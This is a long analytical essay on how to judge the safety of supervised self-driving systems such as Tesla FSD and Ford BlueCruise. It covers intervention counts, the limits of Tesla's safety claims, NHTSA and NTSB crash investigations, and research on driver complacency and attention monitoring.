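Leaving aside luck and other people's reactions, every dangerous error ends in either a critical intervention or a crash. Over 6 million miles, System A's driver makes 599 critical interventions and System B's driver makes five, and each has one crash. A reliable count of critical interventions would immediately distinguish the two systems.

Critical interventions are hard to count reliably. A car can log that the driver braked, but someone has to judge whether a collision would otherwise have followed. A driver who obeys Tesla's instruction never to assume that FSD will stop may brake at a junction where the car was about to brake anyway. If she records this as a critical intervention, the software looks worse than it is. The count also leaves out errors that other road users correct. If FSD pulls out in front of a lorry and the lorry driver brakes, the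 Tesla's driver may not notice anything wrong.

Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024) gave 2024 figures for two versions of FSD from a shared database where some Tesla owners log their drives. In this database, a disengagement is a return to manual driving. Owners often disengage out of discomfort or frustration, and they mark a disengagement as critical when they think safety required it.

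| | Version 12.3.6 | Version 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles logged | About 24,000 | 1,591 |
| Miles per disengagement | 28 | 44 |
| Miles per critical disengagement | 181 | 331 |

The newer version seems almost twice as good, but the whole improvement might be chance. At that rate, 1,591 miles comes to about five critical disengagements, so few that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 980 miles between them. Electrek also warned that the samples were very small, and noted that Tesla had data from 1.6 billion miles and refused to publish its intervention figures.

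Less than three weeks later, CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD 12.5 Shows Massive Improvement, Testers Say* (2024) reported a much larger gain from what appears to be the same database. One user compared versions within the same groups of testers and concluded that a build of version 12.5 was about four times as safe as 12.3.6. This method is an improvement because a nervous owner who intervenes constantly does so with both versions. But only about 12 of the testers had Tesla's newer computer and had reported drives before version 12.5, and CleanTechnica thought the data too limited for strong conclusions. The method also doesn't correct for testers becoming more trusting between versions.

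Even a large, careful log of this kind would not give a crash rate. If every critical disengagement with version 12.3.6 had prevented a major collision, the software alone would have crashed about 3,600 times as often as Tesla's average driver. If only one in 3,600 had done so, the software would have crashed as often as the average driver. Neither extreme is plausible, but the logs don't narrow the range much, because owners were recording how dangerous a moment felt.

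For the same reason, a comparison between companies may mean little. Electrek compared the owners' figures with 95,000 miles between interventions for Waymo, whose cars keep to mapped areas. Different definitions alone can't easily explain such a large gap, but a ratio between the figures is valid only if both count the same events on similar roads. The 2024 figures are also out of date, because they cover software three major versions older than the one Tesla began shipping in November 2026.

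### Road tests and automatic records

A tester can avoid some of these problems by choosing the route and writing down what counts as a failure before setting off. Tesla did something like this in six European cities. It says its drivers put FSD through more than 230,000 "scenario tests", each a single encounter with a traffic light, crossing, roundabout or similar feature. The company reports an overall pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. The pass rate was 98.9% in the 6,974 roundabout tests and 99.9% for giving way to cyclists.

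These results deserve some weight because the testers scored every encounter, not only those in which someone grabbed the wheel. But Tesla tested its own product on fixed routes and counted encounters rather than miles. If a city drive has ten such encounters per mile, which is only a guess, then 230,000 of them amount to 23,000 miles. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that hasn't happened in a given number of trials could still have a true rate as high as three in that number. On that guess, Tesla's clean result would rule out a safety-critical event more often than about every 7,700 miles, so System A would pass.

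Tesla also reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions due to FSD's performance. An average driver, at one major collision per 660,000 miles, would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without one. The engineers were also supervising, so the result mostly reflects safety with an attentive driver. How often they had to take over, and why, would be more informative about the software.

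An independent tester could supply that number, but the same arithmetic would apply. To show with 95% confidence that a car alone has major collisions no more often than once every 660,000 miles, the tester would need to record about 2 million miles without an error that would have caused a major collision. No magazine or consumer group is likely to drive that far on one software version. A short test can still show that a car would be unsafe without its driver. Three attempts to drive through red lights in 1,000 miles would be enough.

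Carmakers can also count events that the car records automatically, so the driver's judgement doesn't determine what counts as an event. Tesla found that automatic emergency braking came on 74% to 84% less often with FSD than when people drove Teslas by hand with the safety features on. This is some evidence that FSD gets into fewer dangerous situations. But a supervisor who takes over early also prevents emergency braking, so the figure still partly reflects the driver's work. Tesla adds that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which may affect when owners choose to use FSD. If owners switch FSD off before the difficult parts of a journey, its record will be better than if it had driven the whole way.

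### Simulating the crash that the driver prevented

Claims about what would have happened are easy to make. In October 2026 Tesla shared a dashcam clip of a car that had started to cross a junction under FSD when another driver ran a stop sign. The Tesla braked hard and the other car passed in front of it. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) quotes the owner as certain that he would have crashed if he had been driving himself. He may be right, but his evidence is his guess about what he would have done. Tesla also chooses which clips to share. The article mentions that a Teslarati writer who uses FSD for about 76% of his driving had just listed five recurring problems that still make him intervene.

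Waymo has tried to replace such guesses with *counterfactual simulation*, which models what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how the company used this method when its test cars still had trained operators, who took over when they saw a problem.

Suppose a test car drifts towards a cyclist and the operator steers away. Waymo takes its recording of how the car and the people around it moved up to that moment, and simulates the next few seconds as though the software had stayed in control. The operator's intervention was critical if the simulated car hits the cyclist, and precautionary if it steers back into its lane. Waymo used individual results to find and correct faults in the software, and added the results together to estimate how the cars would perform on the road. Because each simulation begins with real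 events, it can be much more realistic than one that engineers invent.

This deals fairly well with precautionary takeovers, the main reason raw counts are too high. It doesn't account for errors that nobody noticed, because the calculation starts only when an operator intervenes. A very cautious operator might also take over so early that the simulation ends before the collision would have occurred.

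Other people's reactions are harder to model than the car's. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this as a limit of the method, because whether there would have been a collision can depend on how a human would have responded to the car. A real cyclist might have heard the car and braked. The simulation counts a collision that would never have happened if its cyclist rides on regardless, and misses a real danger if its cyclist dodges with perfect skill. The car's own behaviour is easier to check, and Waymo used a closed course to confirm, for instance, that simulated hard braking matched real hard braking. Waymo still did not think that either simulation or driving alone could show that a system was ready.

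Both Waymo documents date from 2020 and concern professional operators in a company's own cars. Owners have less training and intervene for more varied reasons, so the simulation would have to sort a wider mix of interventions. The data for this may well exist. When NHTSA investigated crashes involving FSD in 2025, it asked Tesla for timelines beginning 30 seconds before the first traffic violation, showing what the software detected, its planned actions and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. If Tesla can produce such a timeline for a crash, it could presumably produce one for a critical intervention.

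### Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement

Tesla says in its release notes for version 15 of FSD that a new vision encoder improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". The encoder turns camera images into a form the rest of the software can use. The critical intervention rate is the right kind of measure for judging the software by itself, but Tesla did not publish its definition of a critical intervention or the rate before the improvement.

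The most important missing figure is how often version 14 needed a critical intervention. The following comparisons assume that the claim is true and that each critical intervention prevents a major collision. If version 14 needed one every 10,000 miles, version 15 needs one every 250,000 miles, and without a driver it would still crash more than twice as often as Tesla's average driver. If version 14 needed one every 100,000 miles, version 15 would crash just over a quarter as often as that driver. Version 15 would match the driver if version 14 needed one every 26,400 miles. Without knowing whether version 14 did better or worse than that, a reader can't tell whether a 25-fold improvement is enough to make the driver unnecessary.

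"Version 14" isn't a precise baseline either, since Tesla revised it many times in the year before version 15. An improvement over the first release of version 14 is less impressive than the same improvement over the last.

It is also unclear what Tesla measured. In its launch announcement it claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases", which could refer to a set of difficult situations that the company uses for testing. Suppose that situations of these kinds account for half of the dangerous errors FSD makes in ordinary driving, and that version 15 makes 25 times fewer errors in them but as many as before elsewhere. The total number of dangerous errors would fall to 52% of what it was, so the car would be about twice as good on the road.

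Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, made a stronger claim on X, writing that version 15 was 25 times safer than version 14 "across the fleet", and that the difference was hard to notice on a single drive and appeared only over millions of miles. If he meant all the driving that FSD does, the objection about selected test cases fails. But Tesla made its claim on the day the software started to reach its first customers, so the evidence presumably came from the company's own test cars or simulation, not from ordinary owners. Playtech's Romanian article *Tesla spune că noul FSD vede mai bine gropile și indicatoarele* sensibly pointed out that a 25-fold gain on a company's metric is not a 25-fold lower risk of an accident. Showing such a drop in risk would require the test conditions, the version used for comparison and results from comparable traffic.

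If Tesla's count of critical interventions includes precautionary takeovers, much of the 25-fold fall could be due to drivers trusting the car more and so intervening less. Growing trust can't explain much of a fall in interventions that really are critical. If the software made as many dangerous errors as before, drivers would have to miss 96% of them to produce a fall that large, and the crashes would be hard to overlook. The claim is therefore much stronger if Tesla filters its interventions, for example by simulation, than if it relies on drivers' impressions.

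Outsiders can hardly check this, because owners had logged only 150,000 miles by August 2024. If version 15 needs a critical intervention every 250,000 miles, a database of that size would contain fewer than one on average. Tesla could settle most of these questions by publishing its definition, the two rates, and the number of miles and kinds of road behind each. Until it does, the 25-fold figure is a reason to think the software has improved, but it can't be used to estimate how safe the software is.

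### Errors under investigation in the United States

NHTSA has investigated two groups of errors by FSD. Carmakers must report certain crashes to the agency under its Standing General Order, and owners can send it complaints. Neither source gives an error rate, but the cases show what kinds of errors FSD makes on public roads. Some kinds are much harder for a driver to correct than others.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies only on cameras, which sun glare, fog or dust can blind. Tesla's "degradation detection" system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after a Model Y with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian and three other cars crashed (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the agency's findings as of 18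 March 2026, when it moved the case to the next stage.

By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had started work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improved system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks it may not have heard of every crash, because limits in how Tesla stored and labelled its data made crashes hard to identify.

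The new stage, an engineering analysis, covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA was also examining whether six more crashes were related. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that NHTSA opens an engineering analysis when it has enough information to suggest a real and significant problem. The agency has not yet found a defect, and it may press for a recall or close the case without finding one.

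The analysis was still under way on 2 July 2026, when the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked how often the detection system correctly recognises poor visibility and how often it fails to, how long it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also requested the miles that Teslas had covered each month with FSD and by hand, which are needed to calculate crash rates, and asked why Tesla had changed the warning for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

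According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that FSD was in difficulty or that they had to act. If so, drivers miss a larger share of these errors than of most others, and an average over all errors is misleading. The intervention rate can then improve greatly while the crash rate barely changes. Suppose 90 of every 100 dangerous errors are easy to spot and drivers miss one in 1,000 of them, while the other ten occur in glare without a warning and drivers miss one in ten. The easy errors cause 0.09 crashes and the hard ones cause one. If an update removes all the easy errors, critical interventions fall 11-fold, but crashes fall by only 8%.

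The nine cases don't prove that glare has this effect. NHTSA was looking at crashes, so the errors it found were ones that drivers had failed to correct. We don't know how many times other drivers saw the same glare and braked.

The other investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), concerns breaches of traffic law. It opened on 7 October 2025 and covered about 2.9 million cars, with 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports fell into two groups. In one, FSD drove into a junction against a red light, sometimes after stopping, and six of these incidents ended in a crash with another vehicle. In the other, FSD entered a lane for oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road the wrong way.

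Several of the red-light incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem there. Rates per mile can mislead because an error that averages one in 100,000 miles nationally may recur at a single junction, giving people who commute through it a much higher risk than the average owner.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, issued in December 2025, listed 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports. In *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Ott (2026) compared the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents, but the October figure included 14 reports that were not complaints, so complaints had risen from 44 to 62. Ott reported in January 2026 that Tesla had been given an extension to 23 February to answer the request.

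Dividing these reports by miles driven would greatly understate how often FSD runs red lights or crosses into oncoming traffic, because a driver who brakes in time usually has no reason to write to a regulator. Tesla puts the total distance driven with FSD at more than 6.5 billion miles, so 58 reports would give an implausibly low rate of one per 112 million miles.

Even a confirmed crash with a sleeping driver and the software engaged can't show how often the software would crash on its own, because people who sleep through an uneventful journey don't report it. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends stresses that investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

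In examining FSD's traffic violations, NHTSA also wants to know whether some of the software's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". It noted that some reports described FSD changing into an oncoming lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene. In December, the agency asked Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

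## Judging whether drivers can correct the system in time

Whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time depends on how long a correction takes. The driver has to notice the hazard, understand that the car won't deal with it, decide what to do, and brake or steer. Perception-response time is the engineering term for the time between a hazard becoming perceptible and the driver starting to respond. According to Koopman, it is a fraction of a second at best, and can be tens of seconds when a situation calls for thought rather than reflex.

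### From noticing a hazard to stopping the car

People notice hazards quickly when they expect them, but often miss them when they are rare. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews the research. In one experiment, half of the driving clips contained a hazard, and younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second of footage to reach 80% accuracy, while older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds. In another, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57% of the hazards even though they were sudden and obvious. A driver whose car almost never makes a mistake is much more like the viewers in the second experiment.

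Understanding and deciding are hard to time separately, so experimenters usually measure total response time. The NTSB describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which people drove manually and sometimes looked at a display inside the car. When they looked back at the road, a hazard occasionally appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds, and some crashed.

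Then the car has to slow down. At 75 mph it covers 110 feet per second. The table gives the total distance to a full stop, using the NTSB's assumptions of hard braking on a dry road and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force.

| | Driver who responds in 1.5 seconds | Driver who responds in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing, understanding and deciding | 165 feet | 220 feet |
| Brakes reaching full force | 22 feet | 22 feet |
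| Full braking | 188 feet | 188 feet |
| Total | 375 feet | 430 feet |

To stop before hitting a stationary car, the faster driver must see it when it is still about 3.4 seconds away, and the slower driver needs about half a second more. Steering around it may take less distance if the next lane is free.

The response times in the table come from people driving by hand, who know that nobody else will brake. A supervisor also has to work out whether the car will brake itself. Suppose a supervised car approaches a red light at 30 mph and normally starts to brake gently 120 feet before the line. Until then, a car that is about to run the light looks the same as one that is about to stop. From that point, the driver has about 1.8 seconds to begin full braking and still stop before the line. A response time of 1.5 seconds is just short enough, but 2 seconds is too long. Someone driving by hand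 doesn't face this deadline, because they would have started braking at 120 feet.

Drivers can avoid running out of time to correct the system by braking early at every light, which is close to the instructions in Tesla's manual. But they are then doing the work the software was supposed to take over.

### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this a loss of vigilance. The NTSB believes later research has shown conclusively that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation.

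Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better machines can make the problem worse. The machine does the routine work, so the operator gets little practice but still has to take over when something unusual happens.

Automation complacency is the decline in a supervisor's attention as a system proves reliable. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a car designed to stop at stop signs. If it stopped at only half of them, its driver would be ready to brake at every one or would switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver will be ready when it fails to stop at the thousandth. He expects drivers to learn how much to trust each ability separately, so they would stay alert at motorway exits if the car often made mistakes there, and relax at traffic lights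 if it had handled the last hundred correctly. A bold warning in the manual would make little difference, since drivers' own experience contradicts it.

Observations of real drivers support this. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues that compared two generations of one manufacturer's system. The later system steered for longer without interruption, and drivers did considerably more things other than driving while using it. This nearly tests Bainbridge's idea directly, but comparing two generations of one manufacturer's system can't show how attention changes as errors become a hundred times rarer.

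Drivers also seem to become less attentive as they get used to a system. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (2024), Mütze, who works on automation for the European Transport Safety Council, describes two studies from 2021. One found that drivers used to such systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. The other found that the longer drivers had used the system, the more likely they became to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

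Mütze also reports a study of Tesla's Autopilot that reached the opposite conclusion, that users did not trust the system so much that safety suffered. The researchers suspected that Autopilot's frequent imperfections had kept drivers attentive. If they were right, the result supports Koopman's reasoning more than it contradicts it, and it fits the 2026 finding that drivers who ran into a system's limits in a city monitored it better. Makers would still have a problem, because nobody would approve a system designed to fail regularly so that drivers stayed attentive.

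### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Drivers might fail to intervene because they are bored or using a phone, but they may also fail while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports test-track experiments in which some drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

In three experiments, 106 people each supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. A Volvo Cars presentation, Ljung Aust's *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (2020), gives the same split of 21 who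 crashed and 55 who did not, and plots both groups by how much they trusted the car.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the threat but expected the car to deal with it. In terms of the four steps, they had noticed but not understood. This matters for driver monitoring because a camera can check where drivers are looking but cannot directly check what they expect the car to do.

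The 28% crash rate is not an estimate of the missed share on public roads. Only 76 drivers took part, so the true rate for this test could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the organisers will keep them safe, and some may have thought a garbage bag wasn't worth swerving for. But even if the share on public roads were a third as high, a maker could not treat "eyes on the road" as proof that the driver was ready to intervene.

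Surveys show that many owners expect too much of their cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, surveyed owners of three manufacturers' systems in a 2024 study that the NTSB cites. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% of owners were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Owners in all three groups said they were more likely to do other things when using the system than when driving by hand, and thought it was safer to do so with the system on.

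*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), another IIHS survey, covered 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan vehicles. Many drivers whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods, and this misunderstanding was not confined to one brand. The survey excluded FSD, and people's answers may differ from what they do on the road.

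### Autopilot crashes with the hazard in view

Investigators can sometimes work out how long a driver had to react before a crash. NHTSA did this for Autopilot, Tesla's earlier system, and published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* when it closed its investigation in April 2024. The report covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. NHTSA examined 143 of these in detail, and for 109 it could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

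| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of the crashes, drivers had at least 5 seconds to react, which is more than enough to stop from 75 mph on a dry road. NHTSA also had data on how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

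These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do, and called Tesla an industry outlier in this respect. The agency's closing summary linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls.

The drivers could not count on Autopilot to warn them by handing back control. Earlier in the same investigation, NHTSA looked at 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of about 8 seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for even a driver with quick reactions to do much.

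In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off Autosteer by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed with nobody steering, and a driver who didn't realize this wouldn't know to take over. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed within 5 seconds.

Because all of this evidence comes from crashes, it can't show what share of the system's errors drivers fail to correct in time. Most of the cases also involved an older system that judged attention mainly by force on the steering wheel. They do show that when drivers failed to correct the system, a correction was usually humanly possible. This suggests that attentive drivers could often have intervened in time, but that many of these drivers weren't attentive enough.

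### Two crashes with a camera watching the driver

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on certain motorways and has a camera pointed at the driver's face. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. The NTSB's report of March 2026 reconstructs both crashes in enough detail to show how a driver can pass the camera's checks without supervising the car.

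On the night of 24 February, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph through San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. The road was straight and lit, so he could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds, and another driver had just swerved round it. But he was looking for a charging station on the central screen. In the last 5 seconds he spent 4 seconds looking at the screen and 1 second looking at the road, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

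None of those looks at the screen lasted longer than the 2 seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices allow. Each glance at the road also reset the timer of Ford's monitoring system, which sounded an alert only after the driver had looked away for at least 5 continuous seconds. The system alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

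Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges by mistake. Ford did not specifically state this in the owner's manual. The NTSB nevertheless thought the Ford's driver understood how BlueCruise worked and what it couldn't do, and blamed distraction and overreliance on the system. If the NTSB was right, better instructions would probably not have saved the Honda's driver.

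The other crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. The driver had been drinking and was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The camera recorded her as looking at the road for the last 5 seconds before the crash, but a picture showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

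The second crash is weaker evidence about supervision in general, because a drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit might well have crashed in any car. Traffic ahead may also have hidden the stopped cars until late. The phone test is more useful because it would apply equally to a sober driver.

Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, CNN). That finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because every part worked as Ford intended and the design still let the San Antonio driver look away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash.

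### The case for having a driver as backup

The best argument for combining people and software is that they have different weaknesses. A driver may be drunk or reading messages, while a radar may fail to identify a stopped car that a person would easily recognise. If the car missed one hazard in 100 and the driver independently missed one in 100, they would both miss only one in 10,000.

Everything depends on the word "independently". It means that the driver is no more likely to miss a hazard when the car has missed it than at any other time. Without that assumption, the sum is:

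share missed by both = share the car misses × share the driver misses among those

Suppose the car misses one hazard in 100, and the driver misses one in five of those. Together they miss one in 500, which is 20 times worse than the promised one in 10,000 but five times better than the one in 100 the driver would miss driving by hand. Supervision can therefore be worthwhile even if the car's and driver's failures are not independent. But if the car missed one hazard in 10 and the driver still missed one in five of those, together they would miss one in 50, and the driver would be safer driving alone.

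There are good reasons to doubt that the car and the driver fail independently. Glare, fog and darkness can hide the same pedestrian from both the camera and the driver. More importantly, drivers pay less attention because the car handles almost everything, and this causes some of their failures. In the Autopilot crashes and in San Antonio, the hazards were mostly easy for a person to see. A human backup should be most valuable in these situations, but the drivers were too complacent to provide it.

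Drivers also read messages when they drive by hand, with nothing steering for them, so someone who can't leave their phone alone may be safer with the system on. But automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings also catch some human errors, and they leave the person driving. The NTSB considers it uncertain whether adding automated lane keeping to these features improves safety further, and settling that question requires data on crash rates.

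Drivers can also override the software wrongly, a risk that the redundancy calculation leaves out. In June 2026, a Tesla killed a woman in her home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the self-driving software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

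### How much complacency would cancel a better system

Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement for version 15 of FSD. The invented System A made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its driver missed one in 600 of them. If an update made the errors 25 times rarer, there would be one every 250,000 miles, but the number of crashes would also depend on how the driver's attention changed.

| Missed share after the update | Miles per crash |
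|---|---|
| 1 in 600, as before | 150 million |
| 1 in 100 | 25 million |
| 1 in 24 | 6 million, as before the update |
| 1 in 4 | 1 million |

The improvement brings no safety gain if the share of errors that drivers miss also rises 25-fold, from 1 in 600 to 1 in 24. A driver could miss one error in 24 without seeming grossly negligent. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have met a dangerous error about every ten months before the update, and about every 21 years after it. Most owners would never see one but would still have to stay ready for it.

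No experiment has followed drivers across so large a change in reliability, so nobody can say where a real fleet would fall in the table. The laboratory studies with driving clips offer only weak evidence. When hazards became 50 times rarer, going from half of the scenes to one in 100, the share that viewers missed rose only from about one in five to more than half. If drivers behaved like that, their misses would rise much more slowly than software errors fell, and better software would make the system much safer. But these figures come from two different studies, and the viewers only had to watch a screen for a short time, without a phone to distract them or months of uneventful commuting behind them.

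Complacency can cancel a large improvement in the system only if drivers were catching nearly all of its errors beforehand, because the share they miss can't rise above 100%. Drivers of the invented System B already miss one in six, so their missed share can rise at most six-fold. A 25-fold cut in dangerous errors would therefore make crashes at least four times rarer, even if drivers caught none of the remaining errors.

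### What cameras and reminders can add

A camera that tracks the direction of the driver's eyes and head is clearly better at detecting inattention than a sensor that measures force at the steering wheel. How much the camera helps depends on the rules for raising an alarm. The NTSB explains that Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter rules for its top ratings than the 2022 Ford system followed.

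| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's requirements for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No running total | Detection once they reach 10 seconds within 30 |
| What resets the count | Glances of 0.4 seconds or less | A 2-second look at the road |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Recorded as attention to the road | Detected |

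The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds, which would have broken the 10-second limit. But another warning might not have prevented the crash. The last warning came 8 seconds before impact, when the Honda was nearly 900 feet away and he still had ample time to stop. He looked at the road, then went back to the screen. Koopman argues that monitoring has to develop into "attention management", in which the car helps the driver stay attentive and stops automating the drive if the driver doesn't.

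Ford did not design its camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment, so the system would not have detected that the Philadelphia driver was drunk. Cameras also can't directly detect when drivers are watching the road but thinking about something else, or when they have the mistaken confidence of the drivers in the Volvo experiments.

The IIHS began rating the safeguards on supervised systems in 2024. Its testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hands, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. These tests give makers a reason to close known loopholes. According to the NTSB, though, the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports have assessed some of the same vehicles differently, and both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. A good rating means that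 a system's safeguards compare well with its rivals', but they may still be inadequate.

In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes forward and hands on the wheel for half an hour. The results on public roads are less impressive. In a 2025 IIHS study that the NTSB cites, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel got a first warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. The reminders may have kept bringing drivers back, or drivers may have learned to leave the wheel alone until they were warned. Either way, the warnings did not teach them to keep their hands on the wheel. Neither study shows that reminders reduce crashes.

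The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, so researchers should eventually be able to compare crash rates before and after the requirement. For now, the evidence supports stricter monitoring as a precaution, but it doesn't justify assuming that monitored drivers are paying attention.

The NTSB thinks designing the system to keep the driver involved is a stronger approach than warnings. One such design is cooperative steering, which stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller and colleagues review research finding that drivers respond faster and with smaller corrections when their hands are already on the wheel. In their own survey, owners of cooperative systems were more willing to keep their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was alongside. Most owners of non-cooperative systems wrongly thought theirs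 were cooperative, so the design may work partly through habit rather than understanding.

Makers have moved away from keeping drivers involved by offering hands-free driving. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, expects people who take their hands off the wheel to take their minds off driving as well. Keeping drivers involved is harder to sell than a driver-monitoring camera because it takes away some of the convenience they paid for.

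### Older drivers

In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses FSD to visit her family and run errands. Elon Musk has said the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Tesla's instructions still require her to watch the road and correct the car. Osmonbekov (2026) described the resulting dispute in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, published in Fortune in November.

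Brian White, a trial lawyer who handles injury claims, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. Someone who relies on the car because of slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems has the same limitations when correcting it. White has a professional interest in the question, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that. The objection to independence applies here too, but this time the driver's weaknesses, rather than the car's reliability, make the backup less dependable.

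Osmonbekov also cites a 2025 study from the University of Iowa that compared drivers aged 75 to 84 with drivers aged 45 to 64. The older group were more likely to be at fault in right-turn crashes and in crashes at traffic signals. The study's lead author thought that declining sight or slower reactions might explain the crashes at signals. FSD handles both turns and signals, so it might prevent some of these crashes. But it has also made dangerous errors in these situations, where a supervisor may have less than 2 seconds to respond.

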